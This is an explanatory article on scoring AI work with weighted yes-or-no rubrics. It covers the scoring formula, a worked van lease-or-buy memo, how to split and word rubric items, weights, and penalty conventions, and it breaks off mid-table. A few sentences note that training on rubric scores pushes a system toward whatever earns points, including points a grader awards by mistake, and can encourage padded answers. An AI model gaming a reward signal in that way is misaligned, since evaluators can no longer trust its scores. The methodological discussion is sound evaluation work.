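# Scoring AI work with weighted yes-or-no rubrics: how it is done and how far the scores can be trusted

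## What a rubric score is and why it is used

A rubric is a written list of requirements for a piece of work, and a rubric score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that shows how much of the list the work meets. Each item on the list is a statement about the work that is either true or false, and each has a weight, the number of points it is worth. A grader, which may be a person or a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots), marks every item as met or not met. The score is the points for the met items divided by the points available. Researchers and companies use this method to assess AI systems on work that has no single right answer, such as reports, medical advice and long computer tasks.

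### A small case and the basic formula

Suppose a small firm needs a delivery van for five years and asks an AI system whether to lease or buy. Leasing costs $30,000 in total. Buying costs $36,000, and the firm can expect to sell the van for $12,000 at the end. Fuel and repairs cost the same either way. Someone who knows the subject writes three rubric items for scoring the answer.

The system's response gives the lease cost as $30,000, compares it with the full purchase price of $36,000 and recommends leasing. It adds that the firm should buy if it expects to keep the van for longer than five years. The grader's verdicts are these:

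| Item | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the five-year cost of the lease | 5 | met | 5 |
| Subtracts the resale value from the cost of buying | 3 | not met | 0 |
| Names a circumstance that would change the recommendation | 2 | met | 2 |

The response earns 7 of 10 points, a score of 0.7. In general form:

S = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

S is the rubric score, n is the number of items, and wₖ is the weight of item k. The verdict xₖ is 1 if the grader marks item k as met and 0 if not. Here the weights are 5, 3 and 2, and the verdicts are 1, 0 and 1.

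*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula and explains that the division makes scores comparable between tasks whose rubrics differ in length or total weight. It also notes that an ordinary answer key is the special case of a rubric with one item of weight 1 ("matches the known answer"). Many rubrics add penalty items, which take points away, and some evaluators use other scoring rules, but most start from this sum.

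### Why answer keys and overall ratings fall short

An answer key works when someone can write down the right answer in advance and a program can check for it, as with multiple-choice questions and much of mathematics and programming. For the van question, the key would be one word, "lease" or "buy". A response that reached the right word from invented figures would get full marks, and a careful comparison would get nothing if one slip led it to the wrong word. The problem is more serious in medical advice, where a response can name the right illness but leave out that the patient should go to hospital tonight.

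Agents are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, and they can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. A simple check of correctness is therefore of little use in training them for safety, so *RUBAS* (2026) applies rubrics to the whole sequence of an agent's actions.

A single overall rating, say from 1 to 10, can be used for any kind of response, but nobody can tell what the number means. A 7 for the van memo could mean clumsy prose or a serious error in the costs. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes two further problems. A grader who judges several qualities at once tends to let one judgement influence the others, which is called the "halo effect". Language models that give ratings directly can also favour one value, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and return whole numbers even when the instructions ask for decimals, which leaves many responses tied.

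A list of items gives partial credit and shows where the credit came from. Anyone who disputes the 0.7 can see which three points are missing and check the memo for them. Across a hundred such memos, the developer can count how often the resale value is missing and work on that. Rao and Callison-Burch add that separate verdicts also help the evaluator, who can measure how well graders agree on each item and so spot badly worded ones.

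The last reason to use a rubric is that it may make grading more repeatable. Two people can check whether the memo includes a subtraction just by reading it, without having to agree on what matters in the memo and how much, as they would if they rated it as a whole. This argument is plausible, but the experimental evidence for model graders is mixed.

Gunjal and colleagues gave model graders of several sizes pairs of answers to medical questions, one approved by practitioners and one deliberately altered. The graders scored each answer from 1 to 10. Graders of every size gave the approved answer the higher score more often when they had a rubric for the question, and the smaller models improved most. Rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer also helped, but less.

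Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, got a less encouraging result. They tested eight model graders with six kinds of checklist and compared three policies: no checklist, a checklist for every response, and a checklist only where the grader's repeated judgements disagreed. When the graders picked the better of two responses, selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations. When they rated a response from 1 to 5, it made no significant difference in any combination. However, the human ratings used as the standard for those scores were themselves inconsistent, with reported correlations for the three experts of only 0.353 on the easier questions and 0.519 on the harder ones.

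In both experiments, the grader used the items as an aid but still gave the final verdict itself, so neither tested the weighted sum. They suggest that a list often helps a grader check the right things, though not for every kind of judgement.

### Holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics

Rubrics differ in how finely they divide the judgement. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, take three grades of fineness from educational assessment and adapt them to language models:

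| Kind | What the grader decides | Applied to the van memo |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | One overall judgement | "7 out of 10" |
| Analytic | A separate score for each quality | Accuracy 2 of 5, completeness 3 of 5, clarity 5 of 5 |
| Atomic | Yes or no for each small statement | "Subtracts the resale value": no |

The weighted yes-or-no list is an atomic rubric, though the terms are not used uniformly. Rao and Callison-Burch call any rubric with separately scored criteria analytic, including one with yes-or-no items. Chen and colleagues regard the holistic kind as more a forerunner of the rubric than a full rubric, because it has no structured set of criteria.

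The word "rubric" has a looser meaning in AI research than in many schools. Teachers often reserve it for a grid that describes several levels of performance for each criterion, and would call a list of yes-or-no statements a checklist. However, an encyclopedia entry among East Carolina University's resources for teachers counts the checklist as a type of rubric. AI papers use the two words almost interchangeably. *AutoChecklist* (2026) defines a checklist as a set of yes-or-no questions for assessing a text, which is an atomic rubric without the weights. Papers also call a single item a "criterion" or, confusingly, a "rubric".

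A yes-or-no item can't record partial success the way a scale can with an accuracy score of 2 out of 5. A memo that omits the resale value fails the item "Subtracts the resale value", and so does a memo that mentions the value without subtracting it. Whoever writes the items therefore has to decide in advance which differences deserve points.

### From school marking to language models

Markers disagreed about scores long before AI. In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent copies of the same two English papers to 200 teachers. *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011) reports that the marks for one paper could differ by 35 or 40 points. Starch and Elliott then repeated the exercise with mathematics, where they expected closer agreement, but the marks varied even more. According to Meadows and Billington's review of research on marking, part of the explanation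 was that some teachers took account of the script's untidy appearance and others ignored it. Even in a subject with right answers, teachers gave different marks when they had not agreed on what earned marks.

Half a century later Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, asked 53 readers from six fields, among them English teachers, lawyers and business executives, to grade 300 papers by college freshmen. Readers could give any of nine grades, and 94% of the papers received at least seven of them. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, where 1 would mean that they ranked the papers in the same order. The researchers imposed no standard because they wanted to see how opinions differ without one, so these figures describe grading at its loosest. Much of the variation was random or peculiar to one reader, but the rest followed a pattern.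 Beyond a core of common agreement, the readers fell into five "schools of thought" about what makes writing good, a kind of disagreement that more careful reading would not remove.

Teachers also give different marks when they agree on the qualities to look for. Brimi repeated the 1912 study with teachers from a single school district who had all attended training on the same set of writing traits, such as organization and word choice. Brimi asked each teacher to build a 100-point scheme from those traits and mark one student essay with it. The 73 of 90 teachers who marked on a 100-point scale gave marks from 50 to 96. The study used only one essay, which was about abortion, and Brimi concedes that the teachers' own views may have widened the spread. But each teacher also had to decide how many points a trait was worth and how well the essay did on it. A weighted yes-or-no rubric sets the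 points before grading starts and reduces the judgement of quality to a yes or a no, which is the main reason to expect more repeatable marks from it.

Some university marking already works this way. Rao and Callison-Burch used 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions, which human markers had graded against 27 yes-or-no items. The data did not include the items' weights, so they estimated the weights from the marks teaching assistants had given. The weights came out close to whole numbers, and for three of the four questions the weighted sum accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in marks. For those three questions, the assistants were in effect applying the formula above.

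Language models came into serious use as graders around 2023. Among the early methods, MT-Bench judged responses as a whole and G-Eval scored separate qualities. Checklists soon followed, and Furuhashi and colleagues describe several from 2023 and 2024. One split a response into single statements to check its facts. CheckEval broke qualities such as fluency into yes-or-no questions and used the share of "yes" answers as the score, which is the basic formula with equal weights. InFoBench used handwritten questions for 500 different instructions, while WildBench used five to ten questions per task, written by two language models.

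Since then the lists have grown and spread to professional fields. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 items for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical dialogues published in 2025. That is nearly ten items per dialogue. Similar collections exist for law and finance. Expert time on this scale is expensive, and in much recent work researchers try to have language models draft the items instead.

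### Three uses

The most familiar use is to compare systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that every system attempts. ResearcherBench has 65 questions about AI research and 931 items, with weights from 1 for a nice-to-have to 3 for a core finding. Rao and Callison-Burch used it to score three systems that search the literature and write reports, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader and once with Gemini 3 Flash:

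| System | Grader: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grader: Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 |

The items, weights and formula were the same in both columns. The systems ranked in the same order, although the gap between the top two was statistically significant only with Claude as the grader. Changing the grader raised the score of OpenAI's system by 15 points out of 100. The two model graders gave the same verdict on 78.5% of the items. A benchmark score is therefore hard to interpret unless the grader is named, and scores from different graders should not be compared.

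A company can also use a rubric to monitor a deployed system, by grading a sample of its responses every week and looking for a drop in the scores. Because each week's scores are compared with earlier ones, both the rubric and the grader have to stay the same. If the company switches to a newer model grader in March, the March scores may change for that reason alone. The rubric also has to suit the requests users send now, which may no longer resemble those its writers had in mind.

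In training, the rubric score can serve as the reward, the number that training is designed to increase. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, find this attractive because developers can see why a response scored as it did and can choose which qualities to reward. Training is also the most demanding use of the score, since it shifts the system's behaviour towards whatever earns points, including points the grader awards by mistake.

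For all three uses, anyone who relies on a rubric score needs to check separately whether the grader applies the items correctly and whether the items together measure what the evaluator wants. A hasty grader who credits the van memo with the resale calculation would raise its score from 0.7 to 1.0, and a more careful grader would correct that. But even with every verdict correct, the memo scores 0.7 while making the wrong recommendation. After resale, the van costs $24,000 to own, $6,000 less than the lease. More careful grading can't fix this second problem, because no item covers whether the recommendation is right.

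## Breaking a task into yes-or-no items

The earlier rubric gave 0.7 to a van memo with the wrong recommendation because the rubric had no item for the recommendation. A writer who starts with whatever is easy to check can easily make this mistake. It is safer to list what a good result must do and only then turn the list into items. The writer splits requirements that contain more than one demand, words each item so that a grader can settle it from the response and a fixed reference, and adds items for errors. The writer then tries the draft on real responses and revises it.

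### The task and a first list

From here on the van example has new figures. A small firm wants a one-page memo advising it whether to lease or buy a van for five years. It supplies a fact sheet:

- The lease costs $400 a month for 60 months.
- The lease allows 12,000 miles a year and charges 25 cents for each mile above that.
- The van costs $35,000 to buy and should sell for $7,000 after five years.
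- The firm expects to drive about 11,000 miles a year.
- Fuel, insurance and repairs cost the same either way.

Leasing costs $24,000 and buying costs $28,000, so leasing saves $4,000. The saving would disappear if the firm drove 16,000 miles over the limit in five years, which means driving about 15,200 miles a year instead of 11,000.

A first list might check whether the response recommends leasing, gives both costs, warns about the mileage limit, fits on one page, and invents nothing. The firm asked for a recommendation and for one page, but a competent adviser would also give the warning without being asked. In *RubricBench* (2026), a test set with human-written rubrics, annotators look for both stated and unstated requirements. Its example is a walking tour for the elderly, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request doesn't mention them.

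Writing down the likely mistakes at this stage also helps. The rubrics in *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, start from a record of the correct answer, the main insight and the common errors for each task. If a response containing those errors would still pass the mandatory items, the rubric is too easy. In the van case, the rubric should catch a hasty writer who compares the lease with the full price of $35,000, or who recommends buying because the firm would end up owning something.

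### Splitting "gives both costs"

Suppose the first draft of item B, on costs, reads "Gives both costs", and a memo gives $24,000 for leasing and $35,000 for buying. One grader marks B as met because the memo gives two costs. Another marks it as not met because the purchase cost leaves out the resale value. Both readings are reasonable, since the item doesn't require the costs to be correct. It also leaves no way to record that one cost is right and the other wrong. The writer therefore replaces B with two items, B1 for the correct lease cost and B2 for the correct purchase cost, so that this memo meets B1 and fails B2.

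Experts also write compound items, and a response that meets only half of one may pass or fail. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, test their company's medical assistant on HealthBench and print some of the items with their verdicts. In one case, a user demands a final cause for a headache but refuses to give details. The item requires the response to answer the query and recommend professional advice. The assistant declined to name a cause but recommended seeing a professional, and the item counted as met. In another case, involving a bleeding patient, the item requires the response to recommend a clotting treatment and give a specific dose. The assistant recommended the treatment without a dose, and the item counted as not met.

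*From Structure to Validity* (2026) gives a model instructions that define an atomic item as one with exactly one requirement that can fail on its own. The instructions also say that when an item is split, the new items must together keep its meaning, and each must be necessary to it. B1 and B2 meet this condition because a memo that gives both correct costs does everything B was meant to require.

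An item that contains the word "and" may need to be split. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), for example, splits in two an item that requires a response to identify George Washington as the first US president and mention his two terms. But elements that only make sense together should stay in one item, an exception that Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) make in *Rubricon*, a method for drafting rubrics with language models. Item C, "names the mileage limit as a risk", is one example. If it were split into "mentions the mileage limit" and "mentions a risk", a memo could get full credit by listing the limit among the advantages of the lease and then warning about parking.

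### Making each item checkable

"Gives the correct lease cost" works as a label for B1, but a grader following it would have to work out the correct cost. The grader that Tkachenko and colleagues use sees only the response and one item, not the original task, so the item must contain everything the grader needs. B1 therefore becomes "States that leasing costs $24,000 over five years". *Chasing the Tail* similarly changes "Mentions the capital city of Canada" to "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa".

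Some items also need a reference document. For example, a grader needs the fact sheet to tell whether a memo has invented a fact. The reference should be the same for every response, because graders who look things up for themselves may find different answers.

Tkachenko and colleagues also offer some tests for a doubtful item. One is whether a good response could fail the item by reaching the right answer another way. A memo that calculated a yearly cost of $4,800 and multiplied it by five would fail "Multiplies $400 by 60", so B1 requires only the result. Another test is where any required detail should come from. If the rubric required the insurance premium, which isn't in the fact sheet, a memo with an invented figure would pass the item and one that correctly noted the premium was missing would fail.

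They also suggest asking whether a response could meet the item and still be wrong about the main question. If it could, they advise dropping the item or giving it little weight. Applied strictly, this would mean dropping or giving little weight to every item in the van rubric except A, "recommends leasing". That goes too far for a memo whose reader wants reasons as well as an answer, but it shows that correct costs can't make up for a wrong recommendation.

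Adding short examples to an item can help model graders agree with human graders. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared items with and without a few examples in brackets, measuring agreement by macro-F1, where 1 is perfect. The examples raised agreement from 0.733 to 0.760 for one research system's reports, and by 0.028 and 0.012 for the other two systems. When a language model rewrote the items with extra qualifiers and its own examples, agreement fell by about 0.2 for all three systems. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewriting shifted the items' meaning and emphasis. A longer item is therefore no safer unless someone checks that its meaning hasn't changed.

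### Items about what the memo should avoid

B1 is a presence item, which the memo meets by containing something. A response meets an absence item by avoiding something or by being correct throughout. For example, "Fits on one page" is an absence item because a memo meets it by not going past one page.

The weakness of absence items is that a blank response passes them. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend in their drafting guide that items begin "Does not ..." for flaws a response might have, but a later step of their method removes many such items because of this weakness. That step suggests replacing "Does not fabricate data" with an item that requires a calculation from the values supplied. It keeps necessary safety items, and those where a negative wording is the only sensible way to test for a common confusion.

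Wording an item as a penalty avoids part of the problem. If "states no invented facts" were worth two points, an empty memo would get both. Item E instead deducts points if the memo "states a fact not in the sheet", so an empty memo neither gains nor loses points on it.

Penalties need careful wording because marking one "met" lowers the score. In their standard instructions, Rao and Callison-Burch tell model graders that "met" means the thing described is present, even when it is an error. E fits this definition well because a grader can point to the invented fact. A HealthBench item that penalizes a response that "fails to direct the user to call emergency" is harder to apply because the grader must mark it "met" when something is missing.

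Some developers leave penalties out. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, a large collection of model-written rubrics, trained a model with and without them. It scored 66.2 on HealthBench without penalties and 63.2 with them, a difference Li and colleagues attributed to graders' poor accuracy on negative items. This result is a reason to test the grader on E before relying on it. Without E, a memo could include invented material and lose no points. Training a system on a rubric with few checks on errors also encourages it to pad its answers.

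### Trying the draft on real responses

Whether the writer should look at responses before drafting is a matter of dispute. The annotators for *RubricBench* could not see the candidate responses, so that they would not fit the items to a response they already preferred. Language models seem to need the opposite treatment. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had models write rubrics and then use them to pick the better of two responses in a test called JudgeBench:

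| Rubric | GPT-4o, % correct | Llama 3.1 405B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 57.4 |
| Drafted from the task alone | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| Drafted with sample responses | 66.8 | 56.0 |

Rubrics written from the task alone made both graders much worse. Letting the rubric writer see sample responses fixed this, but only GPT-4o graded better than it did with no rubric. Human experts can start without samples, perhaps because they know from experience what responses tend to look like. A writer can get most of the benefits of both approaches by drafting the rubric from the task and revising it after seeing responses.

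Suppose the writer now collects eight memos, five from a strong model and three from a weak one, which are the numbers Tkachenko and colleagues use. Item E, as drafted, penalizes every memo that gives the lease cost, because $24,000 is not on the sheet. It only follows from the sheet. The writer changes E to allow for this. One memo warns about "charges for extra miles" without mentioning a limit, and the writer decides that this is good enough for C. After these changes the rubric reads:

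| Item | Short form | Wording for the grader |
|---|---|---|
| A | Recommends leasing | Recommends that the firm lease the van |
| B1 | Gives the correct lease cost | States that leasing costs $24,000 over five years |
| B2 | Gives the correct purchase cost | States that buying costs $28,000 over five years, after resale |
| C | Names the mileage limit as a risk | Names the mileage limit, or the charge for exceeding it, as a risk of leasing |
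| D | Fits on one page | Fits on one page as submitted |
| E (penalty) | States a fact not in the sheet | States a fact about the firm, the van or the lease that the sheet neither contains nor implies |

The same eight memos show which items separate good work from bad. For each item, Tkachenko and colleagues take the share of strong-model responses that meet it and subtract the share of weak-model responses that do. If four of the five strong memos and one of the three weak ones meet C, the difference is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. They delete any item whose difference falls below −0.10, because it seems to reward the wrong thing. This assumes that the strong model does the task better, and eight responses is a small sample, so a person should review an item before deleting it.

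An item that every memo meets has a difference of zero. Tkachenko and colleagues would leave out basic items that any current model passes, and *Chasing the Tail* suggests as a rule of thumb that a model should fail about half of the items. Both suggestions make sense for ranking or training systems. A company that monitors a deployed system may want to keep the easy items, because it is looking for sudden failures on them.

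The most productive check in the *Rubricon* experiments was to deliberately write a bad response that still satisfied the current rubric. A model wrote the response, a reviewer who had not seen the rubric listed the response's defects, and the method turned those defects into new rubric items. Tkachenko and colleagues judged the result by comparing how the rubric and an expert's rubric ranked the same set of responses. Adding the new items raised the average correlation between the rankings from 0.362 to 0.388, more than any other step in the first round of revision.

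### How experts wrote three large rubric sets

Physicians wrote the HealthBench items, some of them for a single conversation. For example, the conversation about the bleeding patient, who has haemophilia and falling blood pressure, has an item for mentioning fluid resuscitation. Other items recur across conversations and describe behaviour on which physicians agreed, such as referring an emergency early and clearly. According to Ravichandran and colleagues, 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations have at least one of these "consensus" items with a positive weight.

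PaperBench tests whether AI agents can reproduce published machine learning research from scratch. To build it, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) approached 42 authors with papers at a 2024 conference, and 20 agreed to help. For each paper, two research engineers drafted a rubric and colleagues reviewed it several times. The paper's author then checked it, often over several more rounds. Each rubric took many tens of hours over multiple weeks.

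Each PaperBench rubric is a tree of requirements. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. The next level lists those contributions, and lower levels cover methods and experiments. The writers kept splitting requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. These final requirements, called leaves, are the yes-or-no items. There are 8,316 in total, with as few as 69 for one paper and as many as 1,963 for another.

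Some leaves test whether the code is right, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper. Matching results would be enough to prove that an agent had reproduced the work, but the other leaves give partial credit to an agent that wrote good code and failed at the last step.

Sharma and colleagues created ResearchRubrics to test AI systems that search the web and write long reports. One person drafted each question and its items, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third independently did a final check, all without using a language model. The paper calls these people experts, meaning that they had a strong scientific or technical background and were skilled at designing tasks. They chose subjects they were familiar with but did not have to be specialists in them. Building the whole benchmark took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per question.

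| Rubric set | Tasks | Items | Items per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 | 48,562 | about 10 |
| PaperBench | 20 | 8,316 | about 416 |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | 2,593 | about 26 |

### Expert or model authors

RubricHub has about 110,000 questions, each with its own rubric. Writing the rubrics by hand would take about three million hours, at 28 hours each, so Li and colleagues used language models in three stages. First, a model drafts items using a set of writing rules and a sample response. The researchers then pool drafts from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and merge duplicates. Finally, a model examines two of the best responses and adds harder items based on what makes them exceptional. The rules specify 3 to 25 items per rubric, but the finished rubrics for writing and medical questions average over 30.

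Li and colleagues tested the stages by training a model with the rubrics from each version of the method and scoring it on HealthBench. With rubrics from a single unguided model, it scored 60.9. The score rose to 63.8 with the rules and sample responses, to 65.0 with several models, and to 66.2 with the harder items. This is a reasonable test because physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, but it measures how useful the generated rubrics are for training and gives little evidence of whether any particular item is correct.

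The argument for having experts write rubrics is that they write correct items and know what matters. In 2025 Starace and colleagues found that models such as o1 were excellent at summarizing papers but could not write a reliable rubric from start to finish. Newer models do better but still don't match experts. The final *Rubricon* rubrics, written by GPT-5.1, produced rankings of responses that had an average correlation of only 0.428 with those from expert rubrics. Part of that gap may be legitimate disagreement, since Starace and colleagues concede that many other rubrics for their papers would be just as valid.

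Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve a model's draft, which is much faster than starting from nothing. Sharma and colleagues avoided this because a reviewer may become anchored to the draft and miss what it leaves out. A quick precaution is for the expert to write down the main requirements before opening the model's version. In the van case, this takes a minute, and the expert would have noticed the missing recommendation.

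### Task-specific or shared items

B1, "States that leasing costs $24,000 over five years", works for only one task. A general item such as "Supports the recommendation with correct figures" would work for a thousand business memos without being rewritten, and the answers would show how often a system gets its figures wrong across all of them. But each grader would have to decide what the correct figures are.

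*RubricRAG* (2026) compared human-written rubrics at different levels of detail on pairs of responses, one written by a person and the other generated to fit unrelated rubrics. Scoring with rubrics written for the specific question identified the human response more accurately than scoring with less specific ones. Shared items are still useful for duties that don't change from task to task, such as sending an emergency patient to hospital. HealthBench's mix of shared and question-specific items is a good model for a large set of tasks.

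### How many items, and how many levels

Extra items cost money to write and to grade, and each adds a chance of error. Tkachenko and colleagues therefore want the fewest items that cover what matters and still separate good responses from bad. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) instructs a rubric-writing model to produce five to seven items, each testing something different. RubricBench allows two to ten.

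A longer list can reveal smaller differences between responses. Shen and colleagues start with 7.4 items on average and have a model split any item that more than two of eight sample responses meet, which brings the total to about 20. In the first round of the *Rubricon* method, the average rubric grew from 20.6 items to 31.0, and its correlation with expert rankings rose from 0.364 to 0.395. Removing weak items then cut the list to 26.7 and raised the correlation to 0.408. So adding items helped, but only when they were good. Six items may be enough for a one-page memo, but a rubric for an agent that works for hours on a research project needs far more to measure how far the agent got.

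Writers must also decide whether to allow a middle verdict, such as "partially met". This suits qualities that come in degrees, like clarity, and gives a nearly correct response some credit. But graders then have to agree on what counts as partial, and Sharma and colleagues found that model graders agreed with people much less when a middle verdict was available. Splitting the item is often a better way to give partial credit. With B1 and B2, a memo that gets only one cost right still earns some credit, and the verdicts show which cost was right.

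### What splitting loses

A memo can get full marks on this rubric and still leave the owner to work out that leasing saves $4,000, which is the reason to do it. It could begin "We recommend leasing, because modern firms lease," give the two correct costs under a separate heading without comparing them, and warn about the mileage limit in its last line, after a paragraph on company image. If it also fits on one page and invents no facts about the firm, the van or the lease, it meets every positive item and incurs no penalty.

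A memo can contain every part a rubric asks for and still lack an argument. PaperBench arranges its requirements in trees, designed so that meeting all the smaller requirements means meeting the larger one above them. That assumption is plausible for reproducing an experiment, where the result depends on definite steps. It fails for a memo, because good advice also depends on how the parts relate to one another. Even PaperBench's trees record these links imperfectly, since their order shows that later requirements depend on earlier ones but not which earlier ones.

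A rubric writer can recover some of the loss by adding an item about a connection, such as "Gives the lower cost as a reason for leasing". The memo above would fail this item. Another item could be "Compares the mileage limit with the miles the firm expects to drive". But the number of possible connections grows quickly, and nobody can list them all.

Other judgements concern the whole piece of work rather than any part or pair of parts. A memo can spend most of its page on a minor risk, or sound so doubtful that the owner puts off the decision, even if every sentence is correct. A broader item, such as "Would let the owner decide without further explanation", can cover such problems, as can an overall judgement alongside the rubric score. Either brings back some of the disagreement that the rubric was meant to remove. In ResearchRubrics, model and human graders disagreed slightly more often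 than average on items about drawing information together.

How finely to split a task therefore depends partly on the grader. Starace and colleagues expect more reliable graders to need less detailed rubrics, because they can judge broader questions. For example, "explains why leasing is the better choice for this firm" could be a sound item for a reliable grader, but an unreliable one might mark it as met for any answer containing the word "because".

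## Setting the weights and computing the score

The van rubric has its items but no weights yet. When one memo gets the recommendation right and another gets the costs right, the weights determine which scores higher. Whoever sets them is therefore deciding which memo the firm ought to prefer. Suppose the writer settles on these:

| Item | Short form | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | Recommends leasing | 8 |
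| B1 | Gives the correct lease cost | 3 |
| B2 | Gives the correct purchase cost | 3 |
| C | Names the mileage limit as a risk | 4 |
| D | Fits on one page | 2 |
| E (penalty) | States a fact not in the sheet | −5 |

The positive weights add up to 20. The recommendation has the largest weight because the firm asked for it, and the page limit has the smallest because a memo of a page and a half would still be useful.

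### Where the numbers come from

Many rubric writers sort items into a few levels of importance and assign each level a number of points. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores long answers against a reference and gives 3 points for a critical point, 2 for a moderate one and 1 for a minor one. Others use a finer scale. The physicians who wrote HealthBench could give an item anything from −10 to 10 points except zero. In *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional research tasks, annotators gave each item a weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

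With evenly spaced levels, three minor items make up for one critical item. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) wanted to avoid this in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*. Their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, asks AI agents to build financial spreadsheets from scratch, and its 129 items fall into four levels worth 12, 5, 2 and 1. Within a category of items, one failure at the top level lowers the score more than five failures at the third level do. The benchmark's finance experts chose these weights by judgement.

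An evaluator can also estimate weights from existing marks, as Rao and Callison-Burch did for college chemistry questions. The weights then reflect the markers' habits, good or bad. The method needs many marked answers to the same question, so it rarely suits a benchmark in which every task has its own rubric. Some researchers therefore ask a language model for the weights.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, suspected that models set weights badly when they have to consider a whole list at once. Their method shows a model two items at a time, in both orders, and asks which matters more for the task. If the answers agree, the more important item counts for a fixed multiple of the other, say twice as much. If they disagree, the items count equally. The method then calculates the weights from the table of all these ratios, as its principal eigenvector.

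If only A, B1 and D are compared, and the model rates A as worth twice B1, B1 as worth twice D, and A as worth twice D, the ratios conflict, because the first two imply that A is worth four times D. The method settles on weights of 0.49 for A, 0.31 for B1 and 0.20 for D. When the conflict in a table exceeds a threshold, the model is given its earlier answers and reasons and compares all the pairs again. The method keeps the new answers only if they are more consistent.

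The comparisons record which item matters more but not by how much. Here they give the recommendation only two and a half times the weight of the page limit, while the writer's own weights give it four times as much. The method also needs many queries for long rubrics, with 20 items requiring 380 per round.

### What a sum takes for granted

Scoring with a weighted sum assumes that the reader's preferences can be represented by adding up a separate value for each attribute of an option. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa discuss such additive value functions in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. With three or more attributes, an additive function can represent someone's preferences only if the attributes are "mutually preferentially independent", meaning that when two options differ on some attributes and share the rest, the person's choice between them doesn't depend on what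 the shared attributes are. For attributes that vary continuously, this condition is also sufficient, given some technical assumptions. For yes-or-no items, meeting it doesn't guarantee that suitable weights exist.

The van rubric can easily break the condition. If the memos recommend leasing, the owner may prefer one with the mileage warning (C) to one with the purchase cost (B2). If they recommend buying, the owner may prefer the one with the purchase cost, because a warning about the lease matters less. C would then have to weigh more than B2 when the memos recommend leasing and less when they recommend buying, which is impossible with fixed weights.

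Two correct costs are also more useful together than separately, because the owner wants to compare them. With weights of 3 and 3, a memo that gives only one cost earns half the points of a memo that gives both, even though the owner can't compare anything. Overlapping items cause the opposite problem. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which a response earned credit for a single recommendation three times, under three similar items, and outscored a more informative response.

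Merging the overlapping items and adding an item for the comparison would help, but the items will still depend on each other to some extent. The sum works best when each item describes a separate merit.

A weight is the value of moving an attribute from its worst level to its best, which for a yes-or-no item means from unmet to met. Keeney and Raiffa also warn against reading the weight as a measure of the attribute's importance in general. Costs are vital to the van decision, but an item that is met by any mention of money would get almost no weight.

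Even when items are independent, adding up the points lets a response make up for failing any item by meeting others. Here, A is worth 8 points, the same as B1, B2 and D together. A memo that recommends leasing and gives the mileage warning, but omits the costs and runs to two pages, gets 12 points. So does a memo that recommends buying and meets every other positive item. The weights therefore imply that the firm would be equally happy with either memo.

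A practical way to test weights is to ask whether that is true. If the owner would prefer the first memo, A needs more than 8 points. For a memo with the right recommendation to always outscore one with the wrong recommendation, A would need more than 17 points, to outweigh the other 12 positive points and the 5-point penalty. At 18 points, A would make up 60% of the positive total, and the rest of the rubric would have little influence.

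### Two ways to score a penalty

Two different memos can get the same score. The first recommends leasing, gives the correct lease cost, warns about mileage and fits on one page, but it omits the purchase cost and invents the claim that the firm already owns a van. It earns 17 points and loses 5 for the invented claim, which leaves 12 out of 20, or 0.60. The second memo recommends buying, meets every other positive item and invents nothing. It also gets 12 out of 20.

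Both calculations subtract the penalty and divide by the positive points:

S = (points earned on positive items − penalty points incurred) / (sum of positive weights)

HealthBench scores each response this way. If a response loses more points than it earns, its score is negative, and HealthBench keeps that negative score. It then averages the scores over all conversations and clips only the average, so the published result lies between 0 and 1.

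The average score depends on whether negative scores are clipped to zero before or after averaging. Suppose a system writes one memo that scores 0.60 and another that meets no positive item and contains an invented fact, for a score of −5/20 = −0.25. The average is 0.175. If the evaluator clipped the negative score to zero first, the average would be 0.30, and the invented fact would have no effect on it.

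The other convention gives credit for avoiding the error and divides by the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs:

S′ = (points earned on positive items + penalty points avoided) / (sum of absolute weights)

For the van rubric, the denominator is 25. The scores compare as follows:

| Response | Subtracting penalties (S) | Crediting avoidance (S′) |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation, no purchase cost, invented fact | 12/20 = 0.60 | 17/25 = 0.68 |
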